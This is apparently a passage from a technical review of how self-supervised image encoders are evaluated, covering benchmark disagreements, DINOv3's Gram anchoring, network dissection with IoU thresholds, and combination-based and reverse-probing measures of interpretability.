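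No method was best across all the tests and datasets. On ImageNet, MoCo ranked fourth of six methods by nearest neighbours (58.6%) but first by clustering (38.3%), while DeepCluster-v2 ranked first by nearest neighbours (63.7%) and third by clustering (31.8%).

Gwilliam and Shrivastava also compared which images each linear probe got right. On ImageNet, the probes for the self-supervised encoders were all correct on 58% of the images, all wrong on 16%, and split on the remaining 26%. On a dataset of North American birds, they were split on 42%. Two training runs of a single method would also disagree on some images, so not all of this disagreement reflects differences between methods. Still, encoders with similar overall accuracy can succeed on different images.

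Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, scored 26 models on ImageNet using five methods: a linear probe, nearest neighbours, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. They then used Spearman's rho to measure how well each score predicted the models' ranking on eleven other datasets.

The linear probe did best, averaging 0.85 across datasets and scoring methods, followed by nearest neighbours at 0.84. On ImageNet, the two gave almost the same ranking (0.99), but only when Marks and colleagues normalised the features first. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that much of the apparent disagreement between probes comes from the scale of the features.

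When the other datasets had new categories, accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet predicted the networks' nearest-neighbour ranking with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.96 for ImageNet nearest-neighbour accuracy. Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels predicted fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets better than full fine-tuning did, and took much less compute. Marks and colleagues suggest that the number of training steps is part of the reason. The other datasets are small, so fine-tuning on them takes few steps, which is more like fine-tuning on a tenth of ImageNet than on all of it. Every score was a worse predictor when the categories stayed the same but the style of the pictures changed.

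Their study also complicates He and colleagues' explanation of the gap between MAE's fine-tuning and linear accuracy. Other researchers had extended that explanation to masked reconstruction in general. Marks and colleagues found the same gap in their data, but noticed that the reconstruction methods mostly use Vision Transformers, while many of the others use ResNets. DINO and MoCo v3 are available with both architectures, and switching either method from a ResNet to a Vision Transformer raised its fine-tuning accuracy relative to its linear accuracy. This comparison covers only two methods, but it makes architecture a serious alternative explanation for the gap.

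All eleven datasets in this study are for classification, so the high correlations agree with the top rows of Ericsson and colleagues' table but are not evidence for or against the bottom rows.

### When a network improves on images and worsens on patches

The studies above compare different networks, but Siméoni and colleagues found that classification and segmentation performance diverged within a single network as it trained. A Vision Transformer outputs one vector for each patch of an image and another, called the class token, for the whole image. The researchers trained their largest encoder for a million iterations and tested it along the way with two linear probes. One probe used the class token to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other used the patch vectors to segment images.

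ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, but segmentation improved only until about 200,000 iterations, then declined and eventually fell below its early level. A smaller encoder, with about a billion weights, showed a similar decline. In maps of patch similarity, a patch at 200,000 iterations resembled its neighbours and other parts of the same object, but by 600,000 it also resembled many unrelated patches. The patch vectors had become more similar to the class token, which suggests that they were losing information about their own location and gaining information about the whole image.

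To repair this, Siméoni and colleagues added a loss term that they call Gram anchoring. Let each row of *X*<sub>S</sub> be the current network's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and let *X*<sub>G</sub> hold the corresponding vectors from an early checkpoint whose patches were still good. The term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2$$

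Each entry of *XX*<sup>⊤</sup> is the cosine similarity of two patches, and the loss sums the squared differences between the early checkpoint's similarities and the current network's. Suppose a patch of sky and a patch of boat had a similarity of 0.1 in the early checkpoint and now have a similarity of 0.6. That pair adds 0.25 to the loss twice, because the matrix lists it in both orders. Rotating all the current vectors together would add nothing, because their similarities would not change. The network can therefore keep changing its features as long as it preserves the similarities between patches.

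Without anchoring, the encoder scored 88.2% on ImageNet and 50.3 on the ADE20k segmentation benchmark, where the score is the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over categories. With the best version of anchoring, in which the early checkpoint processed the images at double resolution, it scored 88.0% and 55.7, and the error in its depth estimates fell from 0.307 to 0.281. A developer choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the version whose patch features were worse for segmentation and depth estimation.

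This is the clearest evidence that an image-level score can miss a large change in a network. However, the ImageNet probe uses only the class token, while segmentation uses the patch vectors, so the two scores don't show that a single vector can keep its accuracy while losing its content. The network may also have retained information about where things were. Segmentation improved markedly within the first 10,000 iterations of anchoring, after a million without it, which would be surprising if the network had to relearn this information from scratch.

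The problem also occurs with images other than photographs of everyday scenes. *HERO* (2026) describes an encoder for microscope images of tissue, trained in a similar way. Its developers applied the same repair, using as the anchor a checkpoint from before the encoder's patch features began to degrade.

### How labels enter label-free training

ImageNet differs from the other tasks in these comparisons because developers have usually tuned their methods to raise accuracy on it. Garrido and colleagues noted this for joint-embedding methods, and Marks and colleagues for self-supervised learning more broadly. This may be one reason why SimCLR-v2 and SeLa-v2 could be so close on ImageNet but so far apart on surface normals, which developers had much less reason to tune for.

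Several choices in training DINOv3 steered the network towards what people later test, without giving it labels. Siméoni and colleagues kept the learning rate constant so that they could continue training for as long as downstream performance improved. They chose the anchor checkpoint for the quality of its patch features. They drew training images from a pool of about 17 billion on Instagram, choosing some for balanced coverage and others for their resemblance to datasets relevant to downstream tasks. They also added existing research datasets, and used batches made up entirely of ImageNet photographs for a tenth of the training.

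In shorter runs, Siméoni and colleagues found that replacing the unfiltered pool of images with their final mixture raised linear accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 87.0% on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species. Again, ImageNet accuracy alone would have given little idea of how large an effect the selection of images had.

Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled pictures carry human supervision even when nobody selects them with a test in mind. A photographer who centres a dog indicates what the picture is about, and whoever adds the picture to a dataset judges it worth including. An image search for "cup" returns many cups with the handle on the right. Training objectives also carry assumptions, because somebody decides which alterations should leave a picture's meaning unchanged. Lao reports that DINO-type models improve on ImageNet when given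 more object-centred pictures, and get worse when the added pictures are more general. Lao acknowledges that the geometry of a scene or the motion in a video can also guide learning, so not all useful structure comes from people.

Kotar and colleagues tested one part of this argument directly. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of images in each category, and this balance, which depends on the labels, remains when a researcher discards them. They made unbalanced versions, the more extreme of which ranged from a single image in the rarest category to 1,000 in the most common. Encoders trained on these did no worse across the 20 tasks than encoders trained on balanced sets of the same size, and those trained on the more extreme version did slightly better. So equal numbers do not seem to matter much, though the unbalanced sets still contained only images chosen for ImageNet.

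An accuracy score is still valid after human guidance of this kind, because it measures whether a probe can recover, say, bird species from an encoder's features, not why it can. But a high score may result as much from the choice of pictures and settings as from the training method, and it is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody had in mind when making those choices.

### What a battery of probes can measure

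In principle, a complete set of probes would settle what an encoder's features contain, but there are too many possible labellings to test. Even 50 images can be given two-class labels in about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) ways. Most of these labellings are arbitrary, and a flexible enough probe could fit almost any of them. A useful set of tests therefore has to fix the type of probe, test it on new images and cover a small number of properties. It then measures how readily that type of probe can read those properties from the features.

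The choice of properties matters more than their number. Ericsson and colleagues' eleven many-shot datasets add little to ImageNet, because a model's ImageNet score already predicts its average over them well. Estimating surface normals adds much more. Tasks that sound alike can also differ. Siméoni and colleagues tested encoders on matching points between two photographs, either of the same object from different angles or of different objects of the same kind, such as two chairs. Web-DINO and Franca, two self-supervised encoders, matched 55.0% and 54.6% of points on the same object, but 32.2% and 51.0% on different objects.

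The quality of patch features may also need to be split into separate properties, which a single segmentation score would not distinguish. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) separates two: how well a probe can recover the local appearance of the image from a patch's features, and how well patches match between views. Gram anchoring with a DINO checkpoint substantially improved matching in a medium-sized Vision Transformer, with small and mixed effects on the recovery of appearance. In a larger one, it made appearance easier to recover from the deep layers but did not consistently improve matching.

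Most benchmark tasks also draw on several properties, which makes a low score hard to interpret. Gwilliam and Shrivastava found that self-supervised features change little when the colours of an image change, as their training encourages, and concluded that such methods would do badly where colour is critical, as with birds. On North American birds, the best self-supervised encoder did score lower by nearest neighbours than the encoder trained with labels (22.3% against 43.3%), but on flowers, where colour presumably matters too, the best self-supervised encoder scored higher (86.2% against 78.0%). ImageNet's labels also distinguish dozens of kinds of bird, which gives the encoder trained on them an advantage unrelated to colour. A researcher has to probe for colour itself to find out whether the features contain it.

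A benchmark can test for an ability only if someone has thought to test for it, and labels are scarce for most things other than objects. If a network has learned a regularity in images that nobody has named, no existing benchmark will test for it directly, although it may raise the scores on other tasks. Benchmarks can also miss abilities that a network loses during training. Siméoni and colleagues could track the decline of DINOv3's patch features because segmentation datasets already existed. Their maps of patch similarity also showed the decline, and these required no labels but had to be inspected by eye.

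## Network dissection: matching single units to named concepts

Looking inside a network can reveal things nobody has built a benchmark for, but it takes time. To find out what a single unit responded to, researchers used to gather the image patches that activated it most and look for what they had in common. One unit in a network trained to recognise places turned out to respond to table lamps. Nobody can do this by hand for every unit of a modern encoder, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated it. The method compares the parts of an image where a unit responds strongly with the parts that carry a label such as "lamp", "wheel" or "brick".

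Dissection examines one unit at a time, so it can detect differences that a linear probe misses. For example, it can distinguish encoder A, which has one unit for shape and one for texture, from encoder C, a rotated copy of A.

### From activation maps to concept detectors

The method needs images labelled with concepts. Bau and colleagues combined five existing collections into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which has about 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of these concepts have masks that mark every pixel they cover, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for a pixel on a black cat's leg. Dissection therefore depends heavily on labels, although it needs no downstream task labels and no training.

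For a unit *k* in a convolutional layer, the procedure is:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network. For each image *x*, record the unit's activation map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the unit responds at each location.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks, interpolating between grid points, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's own mask, *M*<sub>k</sub>(*x*).
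4. Compare the unit's mask with the mask *L*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) of every concept *c* by computing their intersection over union (IoU).
5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

The formula for step 4 is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the vertical bars count pixels. The top line is the number of pixels in both masks, and the bottom line is the number in at least one. The sums cover only images that have some label of the same kind as *c*. Otherwise a unit that responded to brick would lose marks on photographs whose materials nobody had labelled. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector. They call this the number of unique detectors, and ten lamp units add only one to it.

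Suppose a unit reaches its activation threshold on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both masks. The union is 1,000 + 1,500 − 100 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/2,400, or 0.042, and the unit counts as a lamp detector. Yet 90% of the pixels where it reaches the threshold show something other than a lamp, and it misses 93% of the lamp pixels.

Such a match is still unlikely to be luck. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the total, there are 200,000 pixels in all, and lamps cover 0.75% of them. A unit that fired on 1,000 pixels at random would hit lamps on seven or eight of them, compared with 100 here. If a unit fires on a share *m* of the pixels regardless of what they show, and a concept covers a share *c*, the expected IoU is about *mc*/(*m* + *c* − *mc*). This is never more than *m*, which is 0.005 here. A cut-off of 0.04 is low for a lamp detector, but it is at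 least eight times what random firing would give.

The cut-off is much stricter for concepts that cover a large area. Broden assigns every pixel one of 11 colour names, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. A unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels reaches an IoU of 0.04 with such a colour only if about three-quarters of those pixels have that colour, compared with a tenth for the lamps. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can qualify, because the IoU would be below 0.5/12.5 = 0.04 even if every pixel the unit fired on had that colour.

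Some changes to a network leave its dissection results the same. Multiplying a unit's output by ten, or adding a constant, moves the threshold along with the values, so the same pixels pass. Reordering the units has no effect either. Changes to a unit's weaker responses hardly matter as long as those responses stay well below the threshold, so the results depend very little on the lowest 99.5% of a unit's responses. But reversing a unit's sign can turn a lamp detector into a unit that matches nothing, whereas a linear probe would only need to reverse one weight to compensate.

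### Whether people agree with the labels

Bau and colleagues had paid online raters check the labels that dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with its strongest responses highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The check covered only units for which people had already written a description that other people accepted. In conv5, the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units qualified. Raters accepted 71% of dissection's labels for these units and 91% of the human-written labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

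*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, breaks these figures down by kind of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 86% of the labels for scene units and 75% for object units, but only 39% for texture units. The texture figure is rough because there were only 23 such units, but it gives some reason for caution about any network whose detectors are mostly for textures.

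The raters' task was also lenient, because they saw only the images to which a unit responded most strongly. If a unit responds to dogs and cats but to no other animals, all its top images show animals, so a rater would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested many scoring methods for this weakness on vision and language models. They took units with a known or best-matching concept and added false labels at random until the concept appeared twice as common. The share of top images showing the concept, which is in effect what the raters were judging, never fell. IoU fell for 99.8% of the units, and for 93.6% when they instead removed half of the correct labels. By this test, IoU is a sounder score than the human check that Bau and colleagues used to validate it.

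IoU discards information by reducing a unit's response to "high" or "not high". On units whose function was known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, the ordinary correlation between a unit's activation and the concept separated right labels from wrong ones better than IoU did. Correlation scored 0.88 and IoU scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

A unit's name can overstate its abilities even when its score is sound. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took units that dissection had classed as object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet and tested how well each could pick out images of its object. The units missed many images of their objects and responded to many images of other things. Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues'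 results because a unit has to do little to count as a detector under dissection, as the lamp example shows.

### Rotation, batch normalisation and accuracy

An earlier study had reported that random directions in a layer match as many concepts as its units do, which would mean the units have no special status. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all 256. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations caused smaller losses.

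The rotation does not affect what the network can classify because the next layer can undo it, just as an unrestricted linear probe can. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by freezing AlexNet's lower layers and retraining the upper ones from random weights, with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network's accuracy therefore cannot reliably show how many of its units match concepts.

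Bau and colleagues found a similar difference between two normally trained networks, so it can arise in practice without anyone rotating a network. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread during training, changed AlexNet's scene accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of unique detectors. The researchers' intuition is that evening out the units' scales makes it easier for the network to rotate its features as it learns. ResNets use batch normalisation throughout and had the most unique detectors of any architecture in the study, so it doesn't prevent detectors from forming.

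ResNets also have an advantage in the count because their last layer has 2,048 units, compared with 256 in AlexNet's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the number of unique detectors may favour large networks, and when they divided it by the number of units, VGG came first. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer changed accuracy by about half a point but produced detectors for many more concepts. Counts are therefore easiest to interpret when the layers have the same width. Three AlexNets trained from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the counts do not seem to depend much on the starting weights.

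Accuracy does not determine the number of detectors, but the two may still be correlated. Bau and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from many networks to recognise 40 kinds of human action, such as gardening or fishing. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to be more accurate, and Zhou and colleagues found the same on three other datasets. But the networks formed two separate clusters, with those trained with labels having more detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without. This difference alone would produce a positive correlation, even if the number of detectors were unrelated to accuracy within each cluster. The most accurate network on the action task, a ResNet trained on ImageNet, also had fewer object detectors than the same architecture trained on scenes.

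### AlexNets trained without labels

Bau and colleagues dissected ten self-supervised networks, all based on AlexNet. Their training tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, adding colour to black-and-white images, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that accompanies a picture. Compared with networks trained on labels, the self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

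The kinds of detector in each network often made sense given its training task. The network trained on sound had some detectors for people and cars, which make characteristic noises, and the jigsaw network had some for parts of objects, such as heads. The colourising network had almost no colour detectors. This result is a useful check on the method, because the network received only black-and-white images and so could not respond to colour directly.

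Bau and colleagues inferred from these results that self-supervised tasks are much weaker than labels at producing units that match concepts. That may have been true of the tasks available in 2017, but all ten are older than SimCLR, and the conclusion does not hold for some later methods. In *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) dissected ResNet-50s trained with MoCo v2, a contrastive method like SimCLR. They also trained versions that used some or all of ImageNet's labels to decide which images belong together. The MoCo v2 network trained without labels had more detectors in total than an ordinary supervised network.

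Under a linear probe on ImageNet, the same network trained without labels scored 71.1%, below the supervised network's 76.5%. After fine-tuning for object detection on the COCO benchmark, it scored higher, with 39.0 against 38.2. The total number of detectors therefore ranked the two networks in the same order as object detection and in the opposite order to ImageNet accuracy. Dai and colleagues suggest that this total may be a good guide to how well a network transfers to new tasks. The total also rose steadily as they added labels, whereas the number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels. With only six networks compared, these results justify testing the total further but not relying on it.

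### Concept profiles of self-supervised ResNet-50s

*Inter-model Interpretability* (Mustapha, Khreich and Masri, 2022) is a larger study of self-supervised networks. It reports on 13 self-supervised ResNet-50s (though it lists 14), a supervised ResNet-50 and an untrained one. Mustapha and colleagues used a 2020 version of dissection, in which a segmentation model, rather than a person, marks the concepts in the test images. As *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) points out, someone still has to annotate images to train the segmentation model, and dissection can only find concepts that this model was trained to label. The version used in the study covered objects, parts, materials and colours, but not textures.

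For each network, the researchers counted how many of the last layer's 2,048 units matched each of 144 concepts. They scaled these counts by the number of concepts of each kind and reduced them to three axes, which kept 88% of the variation between networks. The first axis mostly reflected the number of units matching materials and object parts. The second rose with the number matching objects and fell with the number matching colours. The third mostly reflected how many different materials a network's units matched.

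The networks fell into three clusters. One, which included MoCo v1, InsDis and PIRL, had many units for materials. Another, which included MoCo v2 and SeLa v1, had many for objects. The third, which contained SwAV, DeepCluster-v2, SeLa v2, BYOL and the supervised network, was low on both of the first two axes. Most of these networks had a similar number of unique detectors, so the clusters differ mainly in how many units repeat the same concepts.

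Mustapha and colleagues then compared the axes with Ericsson and colleagues' scores for the networks on downstream tasks:

- In many-shot classification, networks with more material and part units tended to do worse.
- In few-shot classification, networks with more object units tended to do worse.
- In object detection without fine-tuning, networks with more object units tended to do better when the scoring demanded precise boxes.
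- In estimating surface normals, none of the axes had more than a weak relationship with performance.

They suggest that repeated matches come from simpler detectors. A network with many "car" units, for example, may have separate units for wheels, mirrors and smooth edges, which would help it place a bounding box precisely. This explanation is plausible but untested, and there are others. MoCo v1, InsDis and PIRL are early methods, and MoCo v2 improved on MoCo v1 mainly through a projector, stronger image augmentation and longer training. Those changes could have raised classification accuracy and reduced the number of material units without either effect causing the other. Comparing three axes with dozens of scores on so few networks will also produce some correlations by chance.

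Mustapha and colleagues tested the profiles more strictly. If two networks have detectors for different concepts, each should contain information that the other lacks, and combining them should improve accuracy. They averaged the predictions of every pair of networks, giving the more accurate one more weight. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, for example, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. They then measured how much more accurate each pair was than its better member on textures, aircraft models and everyday objects.

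Pairs with dissimilar profiles did not consistently gain more. On textures, some of the largest gains came from combining InsDis and MoCo v1, which are in the same cluster. On everyday objects, the useful pairs came from different clusters. The test is imperfect because the gain from combining two networks also depends on how accurate they are, and on textures most of the networks that gained had low accuracy. Even so, the profiles failed to predict which pairs would gain more, as they should have if they described what each network has learned. Mustapha and colleagues concluded that the field needs a richer technique than dissection.

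### SimCLR and the untrained network

The untrained ResNet-50 matched a handful of concepts, including sky, floor and person. Mustapha and colleagues found no meaningful pattern in the images that most strongly activated the matching units. Units that fired independently of the image would hardly ever reach an IoU of 0.04, so these matches are probably not pure chance. More likely, units with random weights still respond to simple properties such as brightness, and sky is usually bright. Such units also have many chances to overlap with common concepts that cover large areas.

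Both SimCLR networks matched even fewer concepts than the untrained one, and largely the same ones. Yet SimCLR-v2 had good accuracy on ImageNet and the best estimates of surface normals in Ericsson and colleagues' comparison, so its features clearly contain a great deal of information about images. The number of detectors therefore doesn't measure how much a network has learned.

Mustapha and colleagues suggest that SimCLR encodes information differently from the other networks. Its concepts might lie along combinations of units, as in a rotated layer. If so, it is unclear why training would have had this effect, because MoCo v2, which has the same architecture, a similar contrastive loss and a projector, was among the networks with the most detectors. The cause could also be a mismatch in image processing. Published encoders do not all use the same scale for pixel values, and images on the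 wrong scale could ruin a network's activation maps. Searching for concepts along combinations of units would help to decide between these explanations, and so would dissecting a SimCLR network trained from scratch with the same image processing as the others.

A low number of detectors cannot show that a network has learned little. A high number is better evidence, provided it is well above the number for an untrained network of the same architecture.

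### How the choice of images and thresholds affects the labels

A unit can match only the concepts in the dataset. Mustapha and colleagues found units that responded to pianos, but dissection matched no unit to that concept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that might detect the corner of a room, which Broden doesn't include. A unit can also be too specific to match. One that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap with only a small part of everything labelled "chair", so it might fall below the cut-off.

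The choice of images affects the labels even when the network stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) dissected a scene classifier twice, each time with a different image collection from Broden. The labels differed greatly for 60 of 123 units. The table shows two units with similar labels and two with dissimilar labels.

| Unit | Best label with Pascal (IoU) | Best label with ADE20k (IoU) |
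|---|---|---|
| 9 | potted plant (0.194) | plant (0.082) |
| 318 | TV (0.251) | computer (0.079) |
| 257 | bus (0.279) | tent (0.042) |
| 239 | horse (0.171) | pool table (0.069) |

Unit 239 is labeled "pool table" using one image collection and "horse" using the other, but it probably doesn't respond to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that when they tested a unit against its label from the other collection, the score was usually below 0.04. They suspect that the labels differ because the two collections, Pascal and ADE20k, contain different things in different proportions. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The name that dissection gives a unit is therefore much less reliable than the finding that the unit matches something.

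The activation threshold affects which kinds of concept units are matched to. Zhou and colleagues describe one unit that responds most strongly to paintings and another that responds most strongly to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both is "brown". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports the same tendency in a random sample of 100 units, with lower thresholds favouring colours and higher ones favouring objects. It argues that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation, and that the size of the concepts cannot fully explain the tendency. Size must still play some part, because a unit that fires on only 0.5% of the pixels cannot qualify as a detector for a very common colour.

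The 0.04 cut-off is also a choice, though Bau and colleagues report that other values change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. Researchers disagree about whether 0.04 is too strict or too lenient. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) shows detectors that score below 0.04 but appear to pick out one kind of thing consistently, although these are learned directions rather than single units. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) stresses how little passes even this low threshold. In the ResNet, the architecture with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit.

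The cut-off can affect whether networks appear to differ. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which labels the units of Vision Transformers by a related method, sets a separate threshold for each layer, which produces similar numbers of labelled units throughout. With one fixed threshold, DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder from Meta, would have appeared to have more concepts than the other networks.

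### Whether the axes deserve special attention

SimCLR's result suggests an objection to dissection as a whole. If a rotation can remove most of a layer's detectors without removing any information, the number of detectors may depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. A linear probe can use any direction, so for most downstream purposes it doesn't matter whether a concept has its own unit.

The main reply is that the axes of a trained network are often not arbitrary. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each unit separately, replacing negative values with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. If a layer has two units with values (3, −2), ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Rotating the original values by 45 degrees first gives roughly (3.5, 0.7), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (3, −2) instead of (3, 0), so the rotation has changed what the layer computes. *On the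 Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proved that, among invertible linear changes to a layer's values before ReLU, only reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number can be undone by another such change afterwards. This gives a reason to expect the features a ReLU network learns to line up with its own axes.

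Godfrey and colleagues tested a prediction of this account by dissecting three networks trained on ImageNet. In a standard ResNet-50, rotating the layer's output reduced the number of units that matched concepts, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU that normally follows each block of layers, rotation did not reduce the number. In ConvNeXt, a newer architecture that also lacks an activation function at this point, rotation increased it. Before rotation, both networks without the function had far fewer matching units than the standard ResNet-50. So alignment between units and concepts is a real property of some networks, and it depends on whether an activation function follows each block.

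Alignment also lets researchers find a concept in the network without training a probe. Zhou and colleagues used it to explain a linear classifier's predictions. They multiplied each unit's activation by its weight and listed the units that contributed most. For a photograph that the classifier correctly labelled "gardening", these included detectors for people, arms and potted plants. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that a match between a unit and a concept does not show that the network uses the unit for that purpose, and calls for experiments that test the effect of removing units. Zhou and colleagues' method partly meets this objection, since the weights show how much the classifier relies on each unit. However, it does not show that a unit contributes because of its named concept, and a unit like the one in the lamp example fires mostly outside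 its named concept.

The case for examining single units is weaker for the Vision Transformers behind MAE, DINO and DINOv3. Their blocks normally add their results to a running total without applying ReLU to it, so by Godfrey and colleagues' reasoning there is no obvious reason to favour single units over other directions in the final representation. If such an encoder has few detectors, its concepts may lie in other directions, and a researcher would have to check those directions before concluding anything about what it represents.

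## Concepts carried by combinations of units

Dissection looks for concepts one unit at a time. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) give a reason to expect this to miss many of them. A layer has a few hundred or a few thousand units, and a network that can interpret everyday scenes probably needs more concepts than that, so at least some concepts must depend on several units together.

They tested this on AlexNet with the images used for dissection. For each concept, they learned one weight per unit, added up the weights of the units that passed their thresholds at each location, and used the total to mark the concept's pixels. In the last convolutional layer, this combination did at least as well on new images as the best single unit for 76% of the concepts. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or covered less than 1% of the image. Materials and object parts needed about 8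 units for the best results, objects about 16 and colours about 128.

A single unit can also help represent several concepts. For example, one AlexNet unit responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It may represent something like "farm animal's torso", which is not in the list of concepts.

Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on five AlexNets trained without labels. Combining units improved their scores five- or sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained with labels, which suggests that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more units. These ratios can mislead, because a sixfold rise from 0.01 to 0.06 is smaller in absolute terms than a threefold rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The five networks are also older than SimCLR, but if the pattern holds for newer methods, counting detectors underrates self-supervised networks in particular.

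A layer can even represent more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction in the plane: (1, 0) for dog, (−0.5, 0.87) for car and (−0.5, −0.87) for tree. The first unit has the same value for a car as for a tree, and a car changes both units. Anyone who knows the three directions can still tell which object a picture shows, as long as it shows only one. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works best when few of the concepts occur together.

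### Predicting clusters from concepts

One way to allow for combinations is to ignore the units and ask whether the encoder groups images in a way that people could describe. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, do this in four steps:

1. Sort the representations of ImageNet's training images into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
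2. Describe each image by a list of yes-or-no attributes. These are its ImageNet category and the objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and other properties that models trained with labels detect in it.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict an image's cluster from its attributes.
4. On images held out from step 3, measure how much the attributes reduce the uncertainty about the cluster.

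The quantity in step 4 is the mutual information between the cluster *c* and the attributes *y*:

$$I(c; y) = H(c) - H(c \mid y) \;\geq\; H(c) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(c \mid y)\right]$$

Here *H*(*c*) is the entropy of the clusters, −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>, where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of images in cluster *k*. *H*(*c* | *y*) is the entropy that remains once the attributes are known. It can't be computed directly, so Laina and colleagues replace it with the classifier's average loss, where *q* is the probability the classifier gives the correct cluster. The true remaining entropy cannot exceed this loss, so the estimate errs on the low side. They report the estimate normalised to a maximum of 100.

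The clustering is essential because it limits how information is read out. Raw pixels hold at least as much information about the attributes as anything computed from them, so without such a limit, an encoder that returned the image unchanged would score at least as well as any other.

The three toy encoders from earlier show what the score can detect. With four clusters, encoder A, which outputs shape and texture, puts each of the four kinds of picture in its own cluster. The cluster entropy is 2 bits and the attributes fully determine the cluster, so the mutual information is also 2 bits. Encoder B outputs shape and noise. If the noise is 1 or −1 equally often, there are again four clusters, but knowing the attributes still leaves two equally likely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Encoder C, the rotated copy of A, also scores 2 bits, because k-means depends only on distances and rotation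 preserves them. Reverse probing therefore distinguishes A from B but not from C. Unlike rotation, stretching the features can change the clusters and therefore the score.

Laina and colleagues give two reasons for reversing the usual direction of prediction. Each ordinary probe predicts one attribute, so a researcher ends up with dozens of accuracies and no natural way to average them, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Ordinary probes can also miss combinations of attributes. For example, an encoder might place its pictures at four points along a line, in the order striped discs, plain discs, plain squares, striped squares. A single threshold can separate discs from squares but not striped from plain, so a linear texture probe gets at most 75% right. The reverse probe still scores the full 2 bits, because each combination has its own cluster.

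The reverse classifier is linear too, so it fails on exclusive-or patterns. If one cluster held striped discs and plain squares and another held everything else, the estimate would be zero.

### Where the ranking departs from probe accuracy

Across all the ResNet-50s that Laina and colleagues tested, reverse-probe scores correlated strongly with linear-probe accuracy. Much of that correlation comes from early methods such as MoCo v1, which did badly on both. Among the dozen or so networks trained longest, the rank correlation is only about 0.3. The table lists some of the largest disagreements between the two scores.

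| ResNet-50 encoder | Linear probe on ImageNet | Reverse probing |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-v2 | 67.6 | 68.89 |
| SeLa-v2 | 71.8 | 70.04 |
| OBoW | 73.8 | 71.50 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 71.45 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 68.79 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 68.73 |

PCL-v2 is nearly 8 points behind DINO in accuracy but slightly ahead in reverse probing. The gaps in the right-hand column are small but larger than the variation from repeating the clustering (standard deviation below 0.1 for each of these encoders).

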